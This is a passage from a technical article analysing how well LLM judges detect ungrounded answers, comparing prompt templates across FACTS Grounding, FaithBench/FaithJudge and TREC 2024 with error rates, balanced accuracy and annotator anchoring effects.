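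The implicit span-level template is a fairly clean test of this idea, because it keeps the same definition but replaces the step-by-step line with a list of sentences to label. With this change, Claude's missed errors fell from 45 to 28 of the 62, while its false alarms rose from 23 to 39 of the 344. The other two judges improved only slightly, and still passed nearly everything even though they went through the response sentence by sentence. Gemini's missed errors fell from 59 to 54 and GPT-4o's from 58 to 54.

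Sending each span in its own request reduced missed errors further but raised false alarms for all three judges. With this span-level template, Claude missed 13 ungrounded responses and Gemini missed 49. The template also requires the judge to locate the evidence, so the separate requests may not account for the whole reduction in missed errors.

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) better isolated the effect of splitting answers into claims by giving a claim-by-claim prompt and a whole-answer prompt about the same amount of instruction. In one of the three datasets, the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted a reference text. Four judges scored 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points higher there with the claim-by-claim prompt, and two of the gains were statistically significant. The other two datasets tested whether the judge noticed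 omissions, and the whole-answer prompt did better on them. Listing an answer's claims doesn't show a judge what the answer leaves out. Omissions don't make an answer ungrounded, so the misconceptions dataset is the relevant one here. Its gains are far smaller than the differences in the FACTS table, but its answers were short and the whole-answer prompt already scored at least 93%, which left little room for improvement.

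### Stricter rules

Comparing the "JSON" and "JSON (alt)" templates comes closest to testing detailed guidelines. Both use the same four labels for each sentence and the same output format. "JSON" mainly adds that the judge must be "very strict", labeling a sentence unsupported unless it finds clear, indisputable evidence in the document, and may use world knowledge only if that knowledge is "truly trivial".

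All three judges became stricter, as intended:

| Judge | Missed errors (of 62), alt → JSON | False alarms (of 344), alt → JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 → 21 | 106 → 122 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 → 35 | 14 → 18 |
| GPT-4o | 33 → 20 | 40 → 59 |

GPT-4o caught 13 more ungrounded responses but wrongly flagged 19 more grounded ones, so its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.5%. Its macro-F1 still rose, from 66.8 to 69.7.

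This can't be credited to the strictness rules alone, because the two templates differ in other ways as well. In "JSON", the quoted excerpt must *fully* support the sentence, and the judge may join several excerpts together. Only "JSON (alt)" asks for a near-miss excerpt when a sentence is unsupported. The worked example in "JSON (alt)" says that apples are red, that bananas are green and that the reader should enjoy the fruit, and it contains no unsupported sentence. "JSON" adds the sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" and labels it unsupported because the context doesn't mention the price of bananas or apples. The UNESCO claim about the Forth Bridge is the same kind of case, so the example alone might have led the judges to flag unsupported additions.

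The instruction to be strict applies to both the "supported" and "contradictory" labels, but only strictness about "supported" can change the final verdict, because a response fails whether a sentence is labelled "contradictory" or "unsupported".

Claude's false-alarm rate was already 30.8% with "JSON (alt)", which lacks the strict wording, compared with 11.3% with the implicit span-level template. Something else in the JSON format made Claude flag good responses, perhaps the need to find a supporting quotation for every factual sentence. The paper gives no examples of the judges' replies, so the cause is uncertain.

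### The price of a second check

The double-check prompt caught more ungrounded responses than any other prompt for Gemini and GPT-4o, but it also produced the most false alarms for all three judges. With this prompt, GPT-4o flagged 186 of the 406 responses, including 135 that people had labelled grounded. Someone reviewing these flags by hand would have to reread almost half the set to find 51 of the 62 ungrounded responses.

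The design of the second prompt probably explains part of this. For example, a response about the Forth Bridge might say "The bridge opened in March 1890", and the judge might quote "It opened in March 1890" from a passage where "it" clearly refers to the bridge. The second prompt includes only the quotation, so a strict checker could answer "no". The same can happen when the support for a sentence is spread over several paragraphs and the judge quotes only one of them.

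For GPT-4o, five of the templates form a sequence from lenient to strict, which shows what each further improvement in catching errors cost.

| Change of template (GPT-4o) | Additional errors caught | Additional false alarms | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level → implicit span-level | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Implicit span-level → JSON (alt) | 21 | 29 | 1.4 |
| JSON (alt) → JSON | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
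| JSON → JSON with double-check | 9 | 76 | 8.4 |

Balanced accuracy rises if a change adds fewer than about 5.5 false alarms for each extra error caught, because there were 344 grounded responses and only 62 ungrounded ones. The first three changes are well below that limit and the last is above it. For Gemini, the double-check caught 12 more errors and added 55 false alarms, about 4.6 per extra error caught, so balanced accuracy rose slightly.

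### How sentence errors add up

Small error rates add up in all the templates that judge sentences separately, as in the earlier ten-sentence example. A judge that wrongly flags only 3% of good sentences rejects 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%, of good twelve-sentence answers. At 1% per sentence, it would still reject 11%. To reject less than 5% of these answers, it could wrongly flag only about one good sentence in 230.

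This also means a small change in how a judge treats sentences can have a large effect on whole answers. If every FACTS response had twelve sentences, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 17.2% with the JSON template would correspond to 1.6% per sentence, and its 39.2% with the double-check to 4.1%. Real responses vary in length, and a judge's mistakes tend to cluster, for instance in answers about a confusing table. Clustering lowers the share of answers that fail, because several false flags fall on the same answer.

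The same arithmetic makes a judge look better at catching ungrounded answers than it is. Suppose an answer has twelve sentences, one of them unsupported, and the judge misses such sentences half the time. There is a 28% chance that it wrongly flags at least one of the other eleven. The judge therefore passes the answer only 0.5 × 0.72 = 36% of the time, not 50%. In the remaining cases it gives the right verdict, but sometimes only because it flagged the wrong sentence. The FACTS results compare only final verdicts, so they don't show whether a judge found the error or wrongly flagged a supported sentence.

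A later study of a similar rule found very high failure rates. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) had three judges list the unsupported passages in 916 answers, and an answer failed if the judge listed even one. Human annotators had found 176 of the answers clean. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B failed 837 answers, so it can have passed at most 79 of the clean ones. Google's Gemma-2-27B failed about 99% of the answers. The sample was unusually hard, though, because another detector had already flagged every answer in it, so the 176 clean answers were that detector's false alarms.

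### Are the false alarms really false?

As with the AggreFact summaries, some of these false alarms may come from mistakes in the human labels. This matters especially for sentence-by-sentence prompts, because people who read a long answer as a whole may overlook a single bad sentence.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this in four datasets where people had labelled each summary as a whole. They had five models judge every sentence, then combined the sentence labels using either the strict one-bad-claim rule or a simple average, which still gives a summary with one bad sentence out of ten a score of 0.9. If the annotators had followed the strict rule, their labels should have matched it better. Instead, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two of the datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

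The researchers then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and found 61 unfaithful. These were the clearest cases because five models had agreed on them, so a flag from a single judge would be right less often.

Jacovi and colleagues don't say how their annotators reached a label or how often they agreed. If the annotators worked from an overall impression, some of GPT-4o's 59 false alarms with the JSON template were correctly flagged errors that they had missed, and the lenient templates look better in the table than they should. But labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain most of Claude's 168 false alarms with the double-check, because the annotators would have had to overlook an error in nearly half of the "grounded" responses.

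### Which template was best?

The team used macro-F1 to choose the implicit span-level template for Claude and the JSON template for Gemini and GPT-4o. Using balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing a judge, would have changed two of the three choices. Each cell below gives macro-F1 and then balanced accuracy, which can be calculated from the two error rates. The highest value of each is in bold.

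| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 61.9 / 60.4 | 48.8 / 50.4 | 51.5 / 52.6 |
| Implicit span-level | **70.2** / 71.8 | 56.7 / 55.7 | 55.4 / 54.9 |
| Span-level | 68.9 / **78.3** | 55.8 / 55.4 | 63.1 / 62.7 |
| JSON (alt) | 55.4 / 61.2 | 66.0 / 63.3 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| JSON | 56.0 / 65.3 | **71.5** / 69.2 | **69.7** / **75.3** |
| JSON with double-check | 49.5 / 62.7 | 64.9 / **70.8** | 57.6 / 71.5 |
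| SimpleQA | 55.4 / 54.9 | 51.5 / 52.6 | 47.0 / 50.1 |

Claude with the span-level template has the highest balanced accuracy in the table, but not the highest macro-F1, because grounded responses were so common. Of the responses it flagged as ungrounded, 49 were and 77 were not, which lowered its precision on that label. With equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded responses, the same error rates would have given it the highest macro-F1 too.

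Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure of judge quality, because a judge that passed every response would score 84.7%. Only four of the 21 combinations of prompt and judge model scored higher, and one of these, Claude with the SimpleQA template, missed 55 of the 62 ungrounded responses.

A template that suits one judge can be a bad choice for another. The JSON template had the highest average macro-F1 across the three judges, but using it for all of them would have lowered Claude's score by 14 points. Gemini and GPT-4o passed almost every response unless the prompt was strict, so strict rules helped them. Claude flagged responses more readily even without those rules, and adding them made it reject a third of the good ones.

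### What 62 ungrounded responses can show

Each missed-error rate is based on 62 responses, so one response changes it by 1.6 percentage points. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed by simulation that textbook error bars are too narrow for small test sets, and recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For GPT-4o with the JSON template, which missed 20 of 62, the 95% Wilson interval is 22% to 45%. For "JSON (alt)", which missed 33, it is 41% to 65%. False-alarm rates are more precise because they are based on 344 responses. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 17.2% has an interval of about 13% to 22%.

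The two intervals for missed errors overlap slightly, but this doesn't tell us whether the stricter template was better. Both templates were used on the same responses, so they should be compared response by response. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers such paired comparisons because they cancel out differences in difficulty between items. They require knowing how many verdicts changed in each direction, and the FACTS Grounding paper gives only totals. If the 13 additional catches were the only changes among the ungrounded responses, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. At the other extreme, if the two templates had missed entirely different responses, it would occur about once in ten times. All three judges moved in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely.

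Chance cannot reasonably explain the largest differences between prompts. GPT-4o, for example, missed 58 ungrounded responses with the step-by-step prompt and 20 with the JSON template. The choice between the top two templates for Claude is much less certain, because six fewer false alarms out of 344 would have put the span-level template ahead on macro-F1.

The winning scores are probably also too high, because the team chose the best of seven templates using the same responses on which it reported the scores. When Google later tested the three judges on another 320 responses for the benchmark's second version, their macro-F1 scores were between 53 and 60, compared with about 70 here. The responses were also different, so selection may explain only part of the drop.

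### From judge errors to leaderboard scores

The leaderboard averages the verdicts of the three judges, partly because each model tends to favour its own answers. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*, the page that accompanies the public data, calls the judges "potentially noisy" and presents averaging as a way to reduce the noise.

Averaging does help to partly offset differences in how lenient the judges are. On the test set, where people found 84.7% of responses grounded, the chosen combinations of judge and prompt would report 88.9% (Gemini), 82.0% (Claude) and 75.1% (GPT-4o). Their average, 82.0%, is fairly close to the human figure. The judges fall in the same order on the leaderboard, where Gemini gave all nine models their highest scores on the public questions and GPT-4o gave them their lowest.

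Averaging the three judges' scores still understates the differences between models. With these error rates, the individual judges shrink a true difference to between 38% and 51% of its size, and their average shrinks it to 44%. Two models that differ by 10 points would appear to differ by about 4.4.

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo the shrinkage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, together with a confidence interval. The basic calculation is

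true share grounded = (reported share − missed-error rate) / (1 − missed-error rate − false-alarm rate).

GPT-4o judged 82.0% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's public answers to be grounded, and 50.1% of those from OpenAI's o1-preview. The formula corrects these figures to 98% and 35%, which widens the gap from 32 points to 63. With Claude as the judge, the corrected figures are 91% and 46%.

These corrected scores show how much the judge's errors could matter, but they aren't reliable estimates, because the calculation assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. A longer answer gives the judge more sentences to flag wrongly, so the formula would score a model that writes longer answers as less grounded even if each of its sentences is as well supported as another model's. A better correction would need human labels for some of each model's answers.

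The leaderboard's published margins don't cover any of this. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 91.4% from the Gemini judge has a margin of 1.9 points, which is what random variation in 860 questions would produce on its own. Arawjo warns against significance tests on raw judge scores because a judge's systematic mistakes can make two equally good systems look reliably different.

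## FaithBench and FaithJudge: general prompts against human notes on the same article

Each prompt in the FACTS experiment describes the task in general terms and is used for every document. A developer can also give the judge information about the particular document, such as mistakes that people have already found in other responses based on it. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they make unsupported claims, worked with university researchers to test this method, which they named FaithJudge. On a very hard set of summaries, FaithJudge beat the best general prompt by 15 points of balanced accuracy.

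### A dataset of disputed summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses short articles that dozens of models had already summarised for Vectara's ranking. It keeps the summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Half of the articles are between 106 and 380 words long, far shorter than the FACTS documents. Some are meant to cause errors, such as a text about two unrelated people in the same profession, whom a model might confuse.

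The team wanted difficult cases, because software can already find obvious errors. They ran five detectors on the summaries, three trained classifiers and two language-model judges (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and an article went to the annotators if at least seven of its ten summaries were challenging. After the team removed articles with problems such as stray captions and advertisements, 75 articles and 750 summaries remained.

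This selection makes the five detectors look worse than they are. Suppose each is right about 80% of ordinary summaries and makes its mistakes independently of the others. All five are then right on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the summaries, which don't count as challenging. On the summaries where they disagree, each detector is right only (0.8 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵) = 70% of the time. A sixth detector with the same ability and independent mistakes would still score 80%. Real detectors share many of their mistakes, so a new one would also do worse on these summaries than on ordinary ones, but probably not by as much.

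Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked and labelled the faulty words in the summaries and wrote down their reasons. Two or three annotators worked on each summary, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements. First-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Final agreement for summaries labelled consistent or unwanted was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

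### True but absent from the article

FaithBench has four labels instead of two. An *unwanted* error contradicts the article or adds something false that a reader could not infer from it. A *benign* error also adds something missing from the article, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports the addition, so a reader would find it acceptable. The *questionable* label covers wording that only some people would call an error. A *consistent* summary has no marked errors.

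The claim that the Forth Bridge is a UNESCO site would be benign, so a judge that follows the strict convention should flag benign summaries. But the category does not exactly match "true but unsupported", because some benign claims that rest on logical reasoning would pass Rashkin and colleagues' test as inferences from the source. The annotators also agreed less (0.679) when benign counted as a separate label.

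The convention also affects which models look reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted errors in 48% of its summaries and tied for third best of the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign errors, its rate rose to 83% and it dropped to seventh.

### Three general prompts on four datasets

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared general prompts on four datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search system.) The datasets were FaithBench, AggreFact, the city council meetings from TofuEval, and the summaries in RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers from six models.

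The first prompt was Luo and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt, and the second was the FACTS JSON template. The third came from RAGAS, a tool for evaluating RAG systems, and has the judge check a list of claims. A separate model, Llama-3.3 70B, first split the summaries into claims. The researchers adjusted the wording slightly to suit summaries and to get clearer verdicts. Like most published comparisons, this one changes several features of the prompt at once.

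This table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of the two strongest judges. The second, o3-mini-high, is OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini set to high reasoning effort, so it reasons before giving its verdict with all three prompts.

| Judge and prompt | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RAGAS | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
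| GPT-4o, FACTS JSON | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o, Luo | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high, RAGAS | 77.3 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 72.1 |
| o3-mini-high, FACTS JSON | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini-high, Luo | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |

On average, the short prompt from 2023 did about as well as the much more detailed FACTS template. This is surprising because in the FACTS experiment, GPT-4o did far better with the JSON template than with a step-by-step prompt. The shorter material may explain the difference. A judge that reads only a few hundred words and a short summary is less likely to miss a single bad claim, so it gains less from a prompt that makes it check each sentence.

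The averages hide a reversal. On the TofuEval meetings, the Luo prompt beat the FACTS template by 5.3 points with GPT-4o and 6.4 with o3-mini-high. On FaithBench, it lost by 3.4 and 5.5 points. Tamber and colleagues also tested four open models, and across all six judges the Luo prompt won every time on the meetings but only twice on FaithBench. (The o3-mini-high figure for the meetings may contain a slip. The published table has the same balanced accuracy and macro-F1 for this judge with two different prompts, and again for another model.)

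Some of the reversal probably comes from the way FaithBench was built. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 helped choose the articles using the Luo prompt, so the dataset has an unusual number of summaries on which that prompt fails. The FACTS template was not used in the selection. Without FaithBench, the Luo prompt's average lead grows from 0.8 to 2.2 points with GPT-4o and from 1.2 to 3.4 with o3-mini-high. However, the Luo prompt fell further behind on FaithBench with o3-mini-high than with GPT-4o, even though o3-mini-high played no part in the selection. A prompt may lead different models into the same mistakes, or the FACTS template may really be better on these summaries.

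The choice of prompt mattered more for some of the open models. Qwen-2.5 72B averaged 75.3 with the Luo prompt and 67.4 with the FACTS template. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 67.8 with the RAGAS prompt and about 58 with the other two, possibly because the larger Llama had already separated the claims.

### The opposite order on the same summaries

In the FaithBench paper's own comparison, a Luo prompt outperformed a FACTS prompt with all four judges. The two papers labelled summaries slightly differently. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label any annotator chose, and counted questionable summaries as ungrounded and benign ones as grounded. Tamber and colleagues used the most severe label that a majority supported, and left out questionable and benign summaries.

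The prompts were probably different too. Bao and colleagues describe the Luo prompt as "non-reasoning", which fits the bare version and not the chain-of-thought version. They call the other prompt "FACTS CoT" without saying which of the seven FACTS templates it was. The published scores offer a clue. Bao and colleagues counted 501 ungrounded summaries and 249 grounded ones, so one can use each pair of balanced accuracy and macro-F1 scores to work out how many ungrounded summaries were caught and how many grounded ones were wrongly flagged.

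| Judge | Luo prompt: errors caught (of 501), false alarms (of 249) | FACTS prompt: errors caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100, 20 | 36, 0 |
| GPT-4o | 80, 9 | 26, 2 |
| o1-mini | 130, 9 | 115, 14 |
| o3-mini | 107, 9 | 92, 5 |

With the FACTS prompt, GPT-4o missed 95% of the ungrounded summaries and wrongly flagged 1% of the grounded ones. The corresponding rates in the FACTS experiment were 93.5% and 1.2% with the step-by-step template for the whole response, but 32% and 17% with the JSON template. So Bao and colleagues most likely used the step-by-step template. If so, the two papers' results are compatible, because one compared a bare prompt with a step-by-step prompt, and the other compared a step-by-step prompt with detailed rules for each sentence.

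Bao and colleagues suggest that models may hallucinate while they reason and mislead themselves. For GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, a simpler explanation seems to be that they passed more summaries with the FACTS prompt. They caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, whereas confused reasoning should produce more mistakes of both kinds. The performance of the two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, fell much less, perhaps because they reason at length with either prompt.

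All of these judges missed most of the errors, whichever prompt they used. GPT-4o with RAGAS had the highest balanced accuracy in this comparison, at 62.3.

### How FaithJudge works

FaithJudge is a few-shot prompt, but its examples all concern the same article as the summary under review. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take an article and one of its ten summaries, and hide the human notes on that summary.
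2. Give the judge the other nine summaries with their notes. These include the words that people marked as errors, the related parts of the article, and the label (unwanted, benign or questionable).
3. Have the judge decide whether the hidden summary is consistent with the article.
4. Compare the verdict with the human label, then repeat the process for the other summaries.

To evaluate a new model, the researchers have it summarise the same articles and give the judge the existing notes.

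Tamber and colleagues' conference poster shows how small a change the judge then flags. The article is a CNN report on an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant, and the summary is by Grok-3, a model from xAI. The article describes the plant's product as "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary drops "reportedly". The article says there were no reports of casualties or leaks after an earlier explosion, while the summary says there were none. The judge flagged both changes. It also flagged the summary for describing the plant as moving from Xiamen, because officials had only planned to build it there. That objection is weaker, since the article says the government decided to "relocate" the factory.

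### How much the notes helped

The next table compares FaithJudge with the best of the three general prompts for each judge. The scores are balanced accuracy on FaithBench, without the benign and questionable summaries.

| Judge | Best general prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9 (RAGAS) | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9 (FACTS JSON) | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3 (RAGAS) | 73.2 |
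| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6 (FACTS JSON) | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 (FACTS JSON) | 79.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 (FACTS JSON) | 84.0 |

Five of the six judges gained between 9 and 15 points. These gains are much larger than the differences between the general prompts, and far too large to be due to chance in a set of about 600 summaries. A majority vote of several judges scored at most 80.7, less than o3-mini-high alone.

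With the notes, Llama-3.1 8B gained nothing in balanced accuracy, but its macro-F1 rose from 49.7 to 61.0. Because two-thirds of the summaries in the set are ungrounded, this means it flagged many more summaries than before, and the extra false alarms cancelled out the extra catches. It seems to have learned from the notes that errors were common, but not how to recognise them. Size alone can't explain the lack of improvement in balanced accuracy, because the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5 7B gained 14 points.

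Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of annotated summaries in the prompt. With more examples, the judge caught clearly more of the unwanted errors, while its false alarms rose only slightly. In the last condition, the ten examples included the notes on the summary under review, so that result does not show how the judge would do on a new summary.

With nine examples, o3-mini-high gave these verdicts:

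| Human label | Judged consistent | Judged inconsistent | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 81% |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 57% |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 40% |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 13% |

The 84.0% score is based only on the unwanted and consistent rows. The judge passed 60% of the benign summaries, which the strict convention would count as missed errors. Its balanced accuracy is 80.4% if benign summaries count as ungrounded and questionable ones are excluded.

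The examples may be partly responsible for this leniency. They mark benign additions as departures from the article but also describe them as acceptable, which is an unclear signal for a judge that has to answer yes or no. When the researchers added a separate benign label, the judge gave it to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and labeled 51 consistent and 23 unwanted, so the researchers kept the two-way verdict.

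### What the notes tell the judge

The human notes explain what counts as an error, as detailed guidelines would, but they also show where a particular article tends to cause errors, so these results aren't clear evidence for detailed guidelines. Suppose three of nine summaries of the chemical plant story dropped the word "reportedly" and the annotators marked it each time. A judge with these notes only has to look for the same slip in the tenth summary. A judge with a general rule such as "flag any change in certainty" would still have to find the right word in the article on its own. Tamber and colleagues give a similar explanation on their poster, where they say the examples calibrate the judge to "article-specific details".

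The notes could also raise the score by showing the judge how strict the annotators were. The annotators worked in batches that kept all ten summaries of an article together, so the judge reads notes by the same people whose label it has to match. If they were unusually strict about one article, the judge can copy this and agree with them more often, whether or not they were right. This effect could matter, because Bao and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed before discussing their labels, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistakes in the final labels.

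The judge's prompt also includes how many of the nine other summaries contain errors, which can help predict whether the tenth does if some articles are harder to summarize than others. The other summaries also provide a basis for comparison, which helped ChatGPT in Luo and colleagues' test with pairs of sentences.

Separating these effects would take more experiments. Giving the judge the nine summaries without notes would test the value of comparison alone. Giving it annotated summaries of other articles, or written rules distilled from the notes, would show how much of the help is general. Tamber and colleagues report none of these experiments. Their test with different numbers of examples doesn't separate the effects either, because each extra example adds a summary, its notes and a hint about the error rate together.

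### From FaithBench to a leaderboard

Tamber and colleagues also found a gain on RAGTruth, where each source has labelled responses from six models. They compared the same method with the FACTS JSON template, using o3-mini-high as the judge throughout. For FaithBench, they counted benign and questionable summaries as ungrounded this time.

| Task | FACTS JSON | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business from structured data (RAGTruth) | 75.1 | 85.1 |
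| Answering questions (RAGTruth) | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Summarising (RAGTruth) | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| Summarising (FaithBench) | 65.2 | 77.6 |

The general prompt already did fairly well on RAGTruth's questions and summaries, and the notes added only four or five points there. The researchers left out every RAGTruth source whose responses contained no marked errors, so these scores may not hold for easier material.

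The method needs people to label several answers to every source before the judge can use that source. That is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, where the same notes can be reused for every later model, but impractical for a company whose customers bring new documents every day.

Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) uses FaithJudge to compare models' error rates. By July 2025, it listed 46 models and settings, tested on 511 sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error rate, at 6.3%. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's older detector. FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the wrong order, while the older detector put 16 in the wrong order.

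The error rates are less dependable than the order because they vary with the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three judges evaluate the same responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judges found 31, 52 and 71 ungrounded ones. The old notes may also stop working, because they describe the mistakes of models from 2024 and earlier, and a newer model may make mistakes where none of the earlier ones did. Vectara has since built another leaderboard on articles that it keeps private, and appears to score it with its own commercial detector instead of FaithJudge.

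## TREC 2024: a judge with written instructions against trained human assessors

FaithJudge depends on human notes on each article. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year, researchers instead gave a judge general written instructions and compared its labels with those of trained assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 45 systems and 36 questions from Bing's search logs.

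Each system had to divide its answer into sentences and cite web passages for them. An assessor and GPT-4o then chose one of three labels for each sentence and its passage. *Full support* means the passage backs everything in the sentence, *partial support* that it backs only some of it, and *no support* that it backs none of it. The study covers 10,907 sentence-passage pairs.

A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget only covered checking the first. A sentence could therefore get the label "no support" even if its second citation supported it completely. Each label describes a single citation, so an answer with many "partial" labels may still be supported by its sources taken together.

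### The prompt

GPT-4o's prompt resembles a set of annotation guidelines. It warns that fluent answers may contain slight inaccuracies and suggests Rashkin and colleagues' test, which is whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" before the statement. It defines the three labels in almost the same words as the assessors' definitions. The judge must use only the information in the citation and reply with only the label.

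This is a guideline prompt without reasoning or labelled examples. Each request contains one sentence and one passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. The researchers used one passage per request because GPT-4o seemed to do worse with several in informal trials. They tested no other prompt, so the study shows how closely a judge with these instructions agrees with people, but not whether the instructions helped.

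### Where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed

For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed on 56% of the 6,742 pairs. A shorter conference version, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), gives the full breakdown, in per cent of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
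|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| **Assessor: partial** | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| **Assessor: none** | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

Given these totals, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.33. GPT-4o's labels were also more lenient than the assessors'. It assigned "no support" 1,211 times, compared with their 2,338, and "partial support" 2,421 times, compared with their 1,652.

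In the most common disagreement, the assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". The definitions allow this, because a sentence and the passage it cites usually have something in common. For example, one answer about Taylor Swift said that as she matured she became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices". The passage quoted someone who called her "way less naive" but did not say she was more discerning. The assessor chose "no support", but GPT-4o's choice of "partial support" fits the written definition better.

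This disagreement doesn't matter under the one-bad-claim rule, which counts both partly supported and unsupported sentences as ungrounded. If "full" counts as grounded and the other two labels as ungrounded, agreement rises to 74%. GPT-4o then has a missed-error rate of 27% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, for a balanced accuracy of 74%.

That is far fewer missed errors than GPT-4o had with the step-by-step prompt in the FACTS experiment, where it passed 94% of the ungrounded responses. The instructions may have contributed, but the task was also easier. The judge checked one sentence against a short passage, and many of the unsupported sentences cited an irrelevant passage. GPT-4o gave full marks to 17% of the sentences that assessors found unsupported and 40% of those they found partly supported. As in the earlier experiments, it had more trouble detecting a single wrong or missing detail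 in an otherwise sound statement.

### When assessors saw the model's label first

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to 0.57.

One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Anchoring should be strongest where the right label is least clear, and the figures fit this. The table shows how often the assessors agreed with each of GPT-4o's labels.

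| GPT-4o's label | Agreement from scratch | Agreement after seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The assessors rejected some of GPT-4o's labels. They chose "none" where GPT-4o's label was "full" in 6.3% of pairs, slightly more often than when they worked from scratch (5.9%).

Anchoring may not explain the whole rise. The two groups of questions were different, and the second may have been easier. Some assessors may also have changed their minds for good reasons. For example, an assessor who had overlooked the relevant line in a passage might reread the passage after seeing "full support" and find the line.

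A controlled experiment better shows how strong anchoring can be. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to label the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about COVID-19. Five people labelled each quotation, and the same quotations were used with and without suggestions from GPT-4. Without suggestions, the labels chosen by a majority of the workers on each quotation included only 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions.

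Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions made GPT-4 look much better than it was. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and on 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't rule out anchoring if they have all seen the same suggestion. The suggestions also didn't save the workers any time.

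The 56% from the first group is the fairer figure, because labels that people chose after seeing a judge's verdict are a poor test of that judge. The verdict may have had less influence here, since choosing themes is more subjective than checking a citation, and NIST's trained assessors may be harder to sway than online workers. There is also no clear evidence that the model's help improves the labels. In a companion TREC study, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether passages were relevant to a question, and help from a model did not appear to bring the results closer to fully manual ones.

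A simple remedy is to show annotators the model's label only after they have chosen their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about speakers' attributes, used this procedure. This order keeps the first judgement independent and still lets annotators catch things they have missed.

### The same ranking from different labels

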